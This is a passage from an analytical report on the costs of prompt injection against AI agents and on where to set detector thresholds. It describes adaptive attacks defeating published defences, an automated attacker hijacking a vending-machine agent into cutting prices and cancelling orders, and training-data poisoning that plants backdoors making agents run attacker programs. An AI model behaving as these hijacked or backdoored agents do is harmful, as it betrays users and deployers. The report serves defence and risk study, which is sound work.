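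Testers can look for this risk by replaying each successful attack against other accounts and tasks. Because an average success rate can't show the risk, they should also report the share of assistants that the most widely successful payload can hijack.

### When a few incidents cause most of the loss

Expected loss also doesn't distinguish many small losses from one large one. Fifty $1,000 incidents a year and a 1 in 200 annual chance of a $10 million incident both have an expected cost of $50,000 a year. A company can budget for the small incidents, but the large one might put it out of business.

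Records of conventional cyber incidents suggest that losses are very uneven. In *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021), the average loss from 719 malicious data breaches was 47 times the median. An organisation that estimated L from a typical breach would therefore set it far too low.

Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, found that the chance of a breach exposing at least V people's identities falls roughly as 1/V^0.7, so a breach ten times as large is only about five times rarer. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, found a similar pattern in more than 150 incidents that each affected several insured organisations. Events ten times as large were five to seven times rarer.

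Here is what a factor of five does to the total, with invented counts.

| Loss per incident | Incidents | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1,000 | $10 million |
| $100,000 | 200 | $20 million |
| $1 million | 40 | $40 million |
| $10 million | 8 | $80 million |

Eight of the 1,248 incidents cause more than half of the total loss. A random sample of 50 incidents would probably include none of the eight, and its average loss would then be far too low. If losses followed this pattern with no upper limit, the average loss would be infinite, so N × b × s × L would have no meaningful value.

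*Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) points out that a breach can't expose more records than exist. It found that a power law with a maximum and a lognormal distribution, whose tail eventually falls faster, fitted large hacking breaches equally well. The choice between them affects any forecast of breaches larger than those observed. Henderson and colleagues extrapolate their power law to an event 100 times the largest of 2020–2024, and expect one about every 206 years, with losses of $100 billion to $250 billion. This estimate is rough because they used the number of victims as a stand-in for economic loss, and only four of their events were known to have cost about $1 billion or more. No comparable loss records exist for hijacked agents.

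Multiplying separate averages can also underestimate the expected loss, because a successful attack may at once make a harmful action more likely, hide it from reviewers and extend the agent's reach. Nagaraj and Lee simulated sessions in which these effects occurred together. The product of the separate averages gave an expected loss of $838 per session, while the true average was $1,775. Attacks affected 3% of all sessions but 98% of the worst 1%. The amounts depend on invented parameters, but the product will be too low whenever the factors rise together. L should therefore be the average loss across successful attacks, not across all the agent's mistakes.

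The maximum loss from a compromised agent depends largely on what the agent can reach. If losses follow Maillart and Sornette's pattern up to that maximum, raising the maximum tenfold roughly doubles the average loss per compromise.

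## What happens to the target when attackers choose how often and how to attack?

The calculation so far treats the base rate b and the attack success rate s as fixed, but attackers can change both. They attack more often when an agent is easy to hijack or can reach something valuable, and they can keep rewriting an attack until it works. A threshold based on today's attack rate and a static test (one that uses a fixed set of known attacks) can therefore be far too loose.

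### When an attack pays

Suppose each attempt costs the attacker c and each success is worth G. An attacker who only wants money will attack when the expected gain exceeds the cost:

s × G > c, or s > c / G.

Email makes c very small. If sending a message costs a tenth of a cent, the break-even success rate depends mostly on what a hijacked assistant can do. All the figures in this table are invented.

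| What the assistant can do | Attacker's gain per success | Attacks pay if s is above |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise mail | $0.05 | 2% |
| Search and send mail | $5 | 0.02% |
| Pay invoices | $500 | 0.0002% |

An assistant that obeys 0.2% of attacks becomes a more profitable target as it gains capabilities, even if it resists attacks equally well. If it can only summarise, it isn't worth attacking. If it can search and send mail, each attack message earns the attacker one cent on average, ten times its cost. If it can pay invoices, each message earns a dollar on average. OpenAI acknowledges that its browser agent becomes a higher-value target as it gets more done for the user.

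The attacker also has to find an attack that works. If the search costs F, a campaign breaks even after F / (s × G − c) messages. For the assistant in the middle row, with F at $10,000 and s again at 0.2%, breaking even takes about 1.1 million messages. With a payload that works half the time on every copy of the assistant, it takes about 4,000. An expensive search is therefore much easier to justify when many people use the same agent.

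### How the release threshold changes

The company with 10,000 mail assistants received 2,500 attacks a year, of which 0.2% succeeded. To limit serious incidents to one in ten years, it needed a success rate s of 0.004% or less. Suppose the number of attacks is proportional to the expected gain, s × G, as it would be if doubling that gain doubled the number of attackers who could make a profit.

| | Attacks a year at s = 0.2% | Compromises a year | Highest s for one in ten years |
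|---|---|---|---|
| Attack rate stays fixed | 2,500 | 5 | 0.004% |
| Attack rate follows s × G | 2,500 | 5 | 0.028% |
| The same, with G 100 times larger | 250,000 | 500 | 0.0028% |

In the last two rows, halving s also halves the number of attacks, so compromises fall to a quarter. The company can then meet its target with an s seven times higher than the fixed-rate calculation allows. But if it later lets the assistants pay invoices and G rises a hundredfold, the limit on s falls to a tenth, and an agent that only just passed would now fail with no change to the model.

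A single company can't rely on the looser limit. Bulk senders send everybody the same message without testing each recipient's assistant, and they earn the average return, so one company's improvement barely affects how many attacks it receives. A provider whose assistant reads a large share of the world's mail could expect more deterrence. For everyone else, a fixed b is the safer assumption when the agent improves, but it is unsafe when the agent gains valuable permissions, because attackers who research their targets may then single the company out.

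### Games between attackers and defenders

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game in which the filter and the spammer each have costs and gains. The spammer disguises a message only if the disguise costs less than getting through is worth. In the experiments, getting through was worth 20 units and adding an innocent-looking word cost one unit, so the spammer could add up to 20 words.

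The researchers ran a standard filter, which weighs the evidence from individual words, on messages from a linguistics mailing list. They then built a second filter that accounted for spammers disguising their messages. For each message received, it identified the spam messages that a spammer would have altered to produce it and estimated how likely those originals were.

| Filter | Spammer | Spam missed, of 481 | Legitimate mail blocked, of 2,412 |
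|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Does not adapt | 94 | 2 |
| Standard | Adds words | 481 | 2 |
| Allows for disguises | Adds words | 93 | 0 |

The standard filter caught four fifths of the spam before the spammer adapted and none afterward, a drop that a static test would not have shown. The second filter recovered the loss, but it was given exact information about the spammer's costs and methods. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the second filter missed 164 messages.

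The spammer in this model also knew the filter exactly. Lowd and Meek called this assumption unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*. They studied how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to defeat it, and found efficient ways to do this against simple filters.

When Dalvi and colleagues let the spammer and the filter keep responding to each other, their strategies never stabilized. Words that the spammer added in one round became signs of spam in the next, so the spammer dropped them, and they soon stopped being signs of spam. In *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton examined whether such contests can reach an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy.

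Inspection games, which describe a defender who can't afford to check everything, such as a tax authority, have a simpler equilibrium. Suppose a company can run a check that stops any attack on any task its agent performs. In this invented example, a check costs $0.01 and a successful attack costs the company $10,000. The attacker pays $0.05 per attempt and gains $50 per success, and s is 1%.

If the company never checks, an attack costs $0.05 and earns $0.50 on average, so attackers attack every task. Each check would then save $100 on average, so the company starts checking everything. Attacks are no longer profitable, so the attackers stop. The checks now cost money and catch nothing, so the company checks less, and attacks become profitable again.

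The equilibrium is the point where both sides are indifferent. Let r be the share of tasks the company checks, a the share that attackers attack, k the cost of a check and L the company's loss. The attacker is indifferent when

(1 − r) × s × G = c, which gives r = 90%.

The company is indifferent when

a × s × L = k, which gives a = 1 in 10,000.

The attack rate therefore depends on s and on the company's own costs, k and L. If each check cost a tenth as much, the company would be willing to check at a lower attack rate, and the equilibrium attack rate would fall to 1 in 100,000. If the attacker's gain doubled, the company would check more often, but the attack rate would stay the same.

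In this game, making the agent more resistant can lead to more successful attacks. If s falls from 1% to 0.5%, the company checks only 80% of tasks and the attack rate doubles. Successful attacks rise from 0.1 to 0.2 per million tasks, and the company's expected cost stays at one cent per task. The company gains nothing from a more resistant agent until s drops below 0.1%, where attacks lose money even without checks.

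The company can avoid this result by committing to a checking rate slightly above 90%, whether or not it has seen attacks lately. Attackers who know about the commitment stay away, and the company pays about 0.9 cents per task instead of 1 cent. In practice, attackers may not know the checking rate, and some don't care about money. Still, the game gives a reason not to relax checks just because attacks have become rare.

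Cavusoglu, Raghunathan and Mishra (2002), in *Optimal Design of Information Technology Security Architecture*, studied how much firewalls and intrusion detectors are worth to a firm. A later paper, *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture*, found that a detector's value depends on its detection rate and its false positive rate.

In the example above, a detector could do harm if the company stopped checking tasks at random and checked only those the detector flags. If the detector catches 80% of attacks, an attempt earns $0.10 on average and costs $0.05, so attacks are profitable again. The detector would have to catch more than 90% to deter attackers as well as the random checks did. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu make the related point that, in layered defences, the configuration of one layer affects how the others should be configured.

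### Attacks written for a particular defence

Attackers also choose what to send, and they can adapt an attack in response to how the defence behaves. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against such adaptive attacks. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The adaptive attacks came from automated methods that propose an attack, score the result and try again, and from a contest with more than 500 human participants.

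Two of the defences were meant to stop users from extracting harmful information. The other ten were meant to stop prompt injection.

| Defence against injection | How it works | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on example attacks | 96% |
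| StruQ | Trains the model on example attacks | 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect suspicious inputs | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detects suspicious inputs | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the input disrupts a hidden task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

In static tests, attack success rates were as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against MetaSecAlign. A company that faces 2,500 attacks a year and relies on the 2% figure would expect 50 compromises, but it would have 2,400 if the actual rate were 96%.

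Many of the attacks that got past the detectors did not look harmful, so a detector could have caught them only by also flagging many more ordinary messages. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one part of a defence because detectors stop some unsophisticated attacks.

The percentages shouldn't be used to rank the defences, because the tests differed. The researchers gave their attackers large computing budgets and access to the detector's confidence score, whereas an attacker in real use might see only whether a message had worked. They wanted to know whether each defence could be broken and did not try to measure how hard that was. A 95% success rate under these conditions shows that effective attacks exist, but doesn't predict how many will arrive.

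Failing to find an attack doesn't prove that none exists. On a selection of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A tester using only the automated search would have counted nearly a third of them as safe. The threat model behind a release threshold should therefore also specify how much effort testers must make and whether they may revise their attacks.

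### An automated attacker in training and testing

Automated attackers improved quickly after that study. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes how the company trained its automated attacker, GPT-Red. In each exercise, GPT-Red controls part of what another model reads, such as a web page banner or the body of an email. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defending model earns one if it resists and finishes its original task. Both train at the same time, so GPT-Red has to find new attacks as the defenders improve.

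OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios it had not trained on, replicated from the contest that Dziemian and colleagues described. Against the older model GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, while human attackers succeeded in 13%. Nine months earlier, Nasr and colleagues had found that humans did better than automated attacks. The two comparisons used different scenarios and people, but testers can no longer assume that human attackers will find everything a machine can.

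GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It first practised on a simulation that closely matched the real system and showed it which tools the agent used. It then attacked the real system and achieved all three of its goals, which were to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, have the agent order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

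OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI reports that the training did not reduce the model's general abilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injections, Sol failed a sixth as often as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier.

The 0.05% figure would be a poor estimate of s for a mail assistant because it covers direct injections and comes from the same attacker that supplied the training attacks. On the Gray Swan benchmark of indirect injections described earlier, 3.1% of single attempts against Sol succeeded. Some types of attack may also succeed far more often than the average. An early version of GPT-Red discovered one that worked about 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, and OpenAI reports only that this type of attack succeeds less than 10% of the time against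 Sol.

### Why most possible attacks never happen

The results of adaptive tests can make it seem surprising that anyone's assistant is still safe to use. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains a similar puzzle, why most ordinary internet users escape harm, by arguing that most possible attacks are unprofitable. Under the break-even condition, an attacker's gains must cover the cost of every attempt, including failures, and of finding the attack, so even a real weakness may not be worth exploiting.

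The evidence on AI agents so far fits this view. Malicious injections have risen, but Google's scan of the web found no significant use of published data-theft methods.

Real attackers also lack advantages that Anthropic's stress test gave its attacker, such as 200 attempts at each scenario. Suppose, for illustration, that each failed attempt carries a 5% risk that someone notices and blocks the attacker. The chance of getting through 200 failures unnoticed would then be about 1 in 30,000. For this attacker, the success rate within one or two attempts would be a better measure than the rate within 200.

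However, an attacker who can use the same model can build a similar assistant and test attacks on it in private, much as GPT-Red did with the simulated vending machine. The victim then sees only the finished attack. In 2025, finding an attack still often required skilled people, and automated attackers may reduce this cost, F. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal for this reason, but other groups could train something similar.

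The economic argument is therefore strongest for cheap attacks sent to everyone and weakest for an attacker with a valuable target. A deployer can estimate the two groups separately. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2,490 of the company's 2,500 yearly attacks are bulk messages that succeed 0.2% of the time, and the other ten come from people who have practised and succeed 90% of the time. The bulk messages cause about five compromises a year and the practised attackers cause nine. An agent that resisted every bulk message would still be compromised nine times a year.

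### Malicious documents in training data

Attackers can also try to influence a model before deployment. Developers train language models on text from the public web, and attackers may have written some of that text to plant a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual string of characters. The base rate here is the malicious share of the training data, which is a poor measure of the danger.

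Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and collaborating institutions, trained 72 models for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* to find out how many malicious documents it takes to create a backdoor. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and the larger ones were trained on proportionally more clean text.

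The attack failed with 100 malicious documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter models' training tokens (words or pieces of words). The number of malicious examples also mattered more than their share in fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

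If an attack's success depends on the number of malicious documents, a limit on the malicious share becomes weaker as the dataset grows. Suppose a developer allows one malicious token in a million. The largest models in the study trained on 260 billion tokens, so this limit would allow about 155 documents of the length used there, fewer than the 250 that worked. For a dataset of ten trillion tokens, it would allow about 6,000. To keep the number constant, the developer would have to set the permitted share in inverse proportion to the dataset's size.

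Anthropic cautioned that the backdoor was simple and low-stakes, and that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also argued that getting documents into the training data is harder for an attacker than producing enough of them. Defenders have an advantage because they can inspect both the data and the finished model after the attacker has acted. The study did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

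Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how hard it is to get poisoned text into pretraining data through public comment sections. They found comments on 3.4% of the web pages they sampled. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those survived filtering. Multiplying the three rates gives a success rate of about 0.13% per page, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the dataset would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Automated posting could reach that many, although the estimate ignores any bot protection that isn't visible in a site's page code.

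Later work suggests that 250 documents may not be enough to produce more dangerous behaviour. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters as command-line agents in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. The backdoor made an agent download and run an attacker's program. The researchers put the agents through the usual later training with clean data, and counted a prompt as broken if the agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries.

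When malicious text made up 0.1% of the data, the largest agents failed on 92.7% of prompts if the trigger was an ordinary file path containing a company's name, but on 10.5% if it was a rare string planted in text the agent read. In a single run with only 2,500 malicious documents, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts, even though those documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the earlier study's 250 documents.

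This result limits the 250-document finding but doesn't refute that the count matters. Hu and colleagues kept the total amount of training data fixed, so the number of malicious documents and their share fell together, and the experiment can't show which mattered. *SilentCall* (2026) varied them separately in 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter agent. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 malicious examples, even when 750 made up 49% of the data, and backdoors became common from about 1,000. The count again mattered more than the share, but the number required was higher.

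The evidence on larger models is mixed. Hu and colleagues found that their backdoors grew stronger with model size, but Graf and colleagues, who planted a preference for one brand over another, found that larger models lost more of it during later training. The difference may arise because a general preference has no trigger and ordinary training can wear it away more easily. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that the poisoned share does matter for a model's overall quality, with larger shares causing greater losses on clean text.

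Ordinary testing is unlikely to expose a backdoor. Hu and colleagues trained poisoned agents that performed about as well as clean ones and never produced the malicious command on a standard set of command-line tasks. A tester could run 300,000 such tasks without a failure and learn nothing about what happens when the trigger appears. Hu and colleagues therefore consider it more practical to screen an agent's commands before they run than to rely on clean training data.

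## Where should an injection detector's alarm threshold sit when attacks are rare?

The alarm threshold should sit at the point where lowering it further would do more harm through false alarms than it would prevent by catching more attacks. When attacks are rare, nearly all alarms at that threshold are false, which can be acceptable if the response to an alarm is automatic and causes little disruption. If people have to review the alarms, the threshold usually has to be much higher, because they can check only a limited number.

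### Why most alarms are false

The flag rate, as given earlier, is b × d + (1 − b) × f, where d is the detection rate and f the false positive rate. Only the first term counts real attacks, so

precision = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f).

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. The hypothetical mail detector described earlier had 90% detection, 1% false positives and a base rate of 1 in 100,000. Its precision was about 0.09%, so fewer than 1 alarm in 1,000 was real. If its false positive rate were as low as the base rate, precision would rise to 0.000009 / 0.000019, or about 47%.

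The same rule is simpler in odds:

odds that an alarm is real = odds that any input is an attack × d / f.

In the first case, an alarm multiplies the odds that an input is an attack by 90, from about 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,100. Improving detection from 90% to 100% would raise the multiplier only to 100, while cutting the false positive rate by a factor of 1,000 would raise it to 90,000.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

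Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to systems that detect computer break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare the event is. Axelsson imagined a small site whose computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. Two attempted intrusions a day affect ten records each, so 1 record in 50,000 belongs to an attempted intrusion. If every ten records count as one event, the site has 100,000 events a day, two of them hostile.

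| False positive rate per event | Detection rate | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 1 | 66% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 70% | 1 | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 100 | 2% |

Precision falls by eight points if the detector loses nearly a third of its detections, but by 64 points if false positives increase a hundredfold. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits what an intrusion detector can achieve. A useful detector would need a rate of about 1 in 100,000 per event, and he doubted that any could reach that rate while still catching at least half of the intrusions.

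The revised version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), discusses the person who receives the alarms in more detail. Nobody had yet run experiments on security staff, so Axelsson relied on studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships, which he took to suggest that most operators would stop trusting a device well before half its alarms were false. At his hypothetical site, a single security officer with other duties could in theory investigate 100 alarms a day but would soon learn to ignore them.

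The arithmetic applies to any detector, but the conclusion depends on that officer losing faith in the alarms. A detector that screens an agent's mail can block a message without asking anyone, so false alarms don't lead someone to ignore real ones. Low precision is then a drawback to weigh against the attacks stopped, and it may be a small one.

### How current detectors perform

Published scores rarely show this problem, because test sets contain a far higher share of attacks than real traffic does. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of such detectors. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

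Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, calculated how the performance of two detectors changes with the share of inputs that are attacks. Both detectors are language models that the researchers trained to recognise injections. The better one, based on DeBERTa, scored 0.988 out of 1 on F1, which combines precision and detection rate, when 53% of the test inputs were attacks.

| Harmless inputs to attacks | Precision, DeBERTa | Precision, DistilBERT |
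|---|---|---|
| 90 to 10 | 0.893 | 0.813 |
| 99 to 1 | 0.431 | 0.284 |
| 999 to 1 | 0.070 | 0.038 |

By these figures, an alarm from the DeBERTa detector multiplies the odds that an input is an attack by about 75. If 1 in 100,000 inputs is an attack, only about 1 alarm in 1,300 would be real.

The false positive rate also depends on what the harmless inputs are about. At a threshold of 0.5, the DeBERTa detector flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts but 31% of harmless prompts on security and related topics, drawn from public collections. Raising the threshold helps little, because most scores on such prompts are close to 0 or 1. Shire and Kim added 419 tricky harmless examples to the training data. False positives on similar specially written prompts fell from 48% to 0.1%, but those on the prompts from public collections stayed at 31%. A company whose staff discuss security all day would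 therefore have a much higher false positive rate than one whose staff rarely mention it, even with the same detector.

Abbasi and colleagues found the same dependence in detectors that examine a record of an agent's actions. One detector ranked a hijacked session above a harmless one 88% of the time. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for each real one. Precision would rise to 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and fall to 3.9% if they all resembled hijacks.

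A detector for agents must also handle the data that tools return, such as calendar entries and database records. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran fifteen detectors on three benchmarks. AgentDojo and τ-bench simulate agents at work, in customer service in the case of τ-bench. BIPIA hides injections in emails, tables and programming answers. The first two columns below use harmless AgentDojo data and each detector's default threshold. The other columns give the share of attacks caught on each benchmark when the threshold allows 1% false positives on that benchmark.

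| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged | Harmless tasks blocked | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
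| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

PIGuard gave the harmless output "Password updated." an attack score of 1.00, so any threshold that let it through would also let through nearly everything else. PIGuard did best on BIPIA because its training data included 1,116 BIPIA inputs. Liu found no overlap between Horizon-Labs's training data and any of the benchmarks, but that data did include injections planted in documents and tool outputs. A deployer should therefore test detectors on its own agent's tool outputs, since a high benchmark score may only reflect training data similar to the benchmark.

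Even the best result leaves precision low. Horizon-Labs flagged none of 339 harmless AgentDojo outputs, but by the rule of three this shows only that its false positive rate is below about 0.9%. Its rate on τ-bench was 0.7%. If 1 in 100,000 inputs is an attack, a detector with a 0.7% false positive rate would raise about 700 false alarms for every real one, even if it caught every attack.

All of these detection rates come from static tests, so attackers who adapt would lower them. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 detectors on attacks against web-browsing agents, and most failed when the malicious text contained no explicit instruction. Combining several detectors caught more attacks but also flagged slightly more harmless content.

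### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

Suppose a detector's score implies that a particular input has probability p of being an attack. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a missed attack. Flagging the input costs C_FP if it is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Passing it costs C_FN if it is an attack, so the expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

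p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

In an invented example, a false alarm costs $0.10 on average, because someone occasionally has to retrieve a message from quarantine. A successful attack costs $500,000, and 0.2% of the attacks that reach the agent succeed, so a miss costs $1,000 on average. The detector should then flag any message with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being an attack, even though a message near that threshold is almost certainly harmless.

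The next table applies these costs to ten million messages, 100 of them attacks. The detection and false positive rates are also invented, and the costs are rounded.

| Alarm threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | – | – | – | $100,000 |
| Very high | 40% | 0.001% | 29% | $60,000 |
| High | 70% | 0.1% | 0.7% | $31,000 |
| Medium | 90% | 1% | 0.09% | $20,000 |
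| Low | 98% | 10% | 0.01% | $102,000 |

The medium threshold costs the least overall, even though it produces more than 1,100 false alarms for each real one. Its false alarms cost $10,000, and it stops 90 attacks that would have cost $90,000. The very high threshold has by far the best precision but costs three times as much overall. Lowering the threshold from medium to low would stop eight more attacks, saving $8,000, but would add 900,000 false alarms costing $90,000.

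This result depends on false alarms being cheap. If each one cost $5, because a blocked message might be a customer's order, the medium threshold would cost $510,000, more than having no detector. The very high threshold would then be the cheapest, at about $60,500.

The cost of a miss depends on the agent as well as the attack. If a better model cut the success rate of missed attacks from 0.2% to 0.02%, a miss would cost $100 instead of $1,000. The high threshold would then be cheapest, so a more resistant agent needs a less sensitive detector.

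*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested whether the attacks a detector misses are too weak to succeed, using 210 injections against two small open-weight models with no other defence. On the larger model, 38% of the attacks that ProtectAI v2 missed succeeded, compared with 46% of those it caught. For the larger version of Prompt Guard 2, the figures were 44% for missed attacks and 37% for caught ones. The uncertainty ranges overlap for both detectors, so the study gives no reason to discount missed attacks, though it can't rule out a moderate difference. A stronger agent would resist more of both the missed and the caught attacks.

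Applying the rule also requires converting the detector's score into p, which the score usually overstates. Suppose a detector was trained on equal numbers of attacks and harmless inputs, and its scores are accurate probabilities for that mixture. In that mixture, a score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1 that the input is an attack. In traffic where 1 input in 100,000 is an attack, the odds are 100,000 times lower, so p is about 0.1%. The cut-off of p = 1 in 10,000 corresponds to a score of about 0.91.

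That conversion may not hold after retraining. Shire and Kim trained the same DeBERTa detector five times, changing only the random starting point, and each time chose the threshold with the best F1. The thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. A deployer therefore has to reset the threshold for each version of a detector.

### Fixing the false positive rate

The cost rule requires an estimate of b, which few deployers have. A common alternative, the Neyman-Pearson approach, is to fix the highest acceptable false positive rate and catch as many attacks as possible within it. The LLMail-Inject contest used a 5% limit, and researchers often use 1%. A tester needs only harmless inputs to set the threshold, which stays the same when attackers become more or less active.

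But choosing a limit on false positives is still a judgement about costs. In the table above, a 1% limit selects the medium threshold and a 0.1% limit selects the high one. The medium threshold is the right choice if a miss costs $1,000, but not if it costs $100. A team that picks 1% because other researchers use it is making that judgement without considering its own losses.

Testers also tend to set the threshold using too little data. *PVDetector* (2026) used 100 harmless queries to set its threshold, with a target of at most 1% false positives. One flagged query out of 100 is compatible with a true rate as high as 4.7%. Setting a threshold for a limit of 1 in 100,000 would require several hundred thousand harmless inputs.

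A threshold that keeps false positives within the limit on one kind of text may produce far too many on another. Biswas set thresholds for 1% false positives on standalone prompts and then applied them to harmless emails and tables. ProtectAI v2 flagged 40% of those documents, the larger Prompt Guard 2 flagged 15%, and the smaller one flagged 3%. Biswas also stresses that the detectors were confident when they missed attacks, giving them average scores of 0.01 or less. These low scores are weaker evidence of confidence than they seem, because the thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028 and any missed attack had to score below them. They do mean that lowering the thresholds could have helped only a little.

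The limit must also specify what it counts. Many detectors split a long document into overlapping windows and flag the document if any window scores too high. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives the formula for N windows with a false positive rate of f each:

false positive rate per document = 1 − (1 − f)^N.

If a detector has a 1% false alarm rate per window, a 2,000-word document with 402 windows would trigger a false alarm 98% of the time. Keeping the rate per document at 1% would require a rate per window of about 1 in 40,000. These figures assume that windows fail independently, but overlapping windows share text, so the real rate for a document is probably lower. False alarms also compound across a task. An agent that reads 50 tool outputs, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, would have about 40% of its harmless tasks interrupted.

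### When the base rate is unknown or attackers set it

A deployer who distrusts any estimate of b can choose the threshold whose worst possible cost is lowest. Statisticians call this the minimax choice. For a given threshold, the expected cost per input is

b × (1 − d) × C_FN + (1 − b) × f × C_FP.

This is a straight line in b, so the worst case is at one end, where either every input is an attack or none is. If the detector can trade the two kinds of error smoothly, the minimax threshold makes the two ends equal:

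(1 − d) × C_FN = f × C_FP.

With the costs used above, the miss rate would have to be one ten-thousandth of the false positive rate. In practice, the detector would have to flag almost every message, because the calculation includes the case where all of them are attacks.

Limiting b to a plausible range gives a more useful answer. The table shows the total cost for ten million messages, using the same invented rates and costs.

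| Alarm threshold | b = 1 in 1,000,000 | b = 1 in 100,000 | b = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | $6,000 | $60,000 | $600,000 |
| High | $4,000 | $31,000 | $301,000 |
| Medium | $11,000 | $20,000 | $110,000 |
| Low | $100,000 | $102,000 | $120,000 |

The medium threshold has the lowest worst-case cost, $110,000. It costs $7,000 more than the high threshold if attacks are at the rare end of the range, but $191,000 less if they are at the common end. A company can start with the medium threshold and raise it later if reviews of flagged messages show that attacks are rarer than it feared.

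The threshold can also affect b, because attackers stop when attacks no longer pay. In the earlier example of an assistant that can search and send mail, each success earns the attacker $5 and each message costs a tenth of a cent, so an attack pays if more than 0.02% of messages succeed. Since the agent obeys 0.2% of the attacks that reach it, the detector has to catch more than 90% to make attacking unprofitable. The medium threshold is right at that limit, while at the high threshold attackers still earn three times what they spend. As before, this deterrent matters mainly to large providers.

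Attackers can also lower the detection rate by changing their text. If adapted attacks cut the detection rate at the medium threshold from 90% to 10%, the total cost at a base rate of 1 in 100,000 would be $100,000, the same as with no detector. A lower threshold would help only if the adapted attacks still scored higher than most harmless messages. The adaptive tests described earlier suggest that many wouldn't, so a deployer should compare thresholds using detection rates measured against adaptive attacks.

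### How the response changes the threshold

The cost of a false alarm depends on what the system does next. A response may also stop only some of the attacks it is applied to. If e is the share it stops, flagging is worthwhile when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + e × C_FN).

The values of C_FP and e below are invented, and a miss again costs $1,000.

| Response to an alarm | Cost of a false alarm | Share of flagged attacks stopped | Respond if p is above |
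|---|---|---|---|
| Block the message | $0.10 | 100% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Remove the suspect text | $0.05 | 80% | 1 in 16,000 |
| Ask the user | $0.20 | 50% | 1 in 2,500 |
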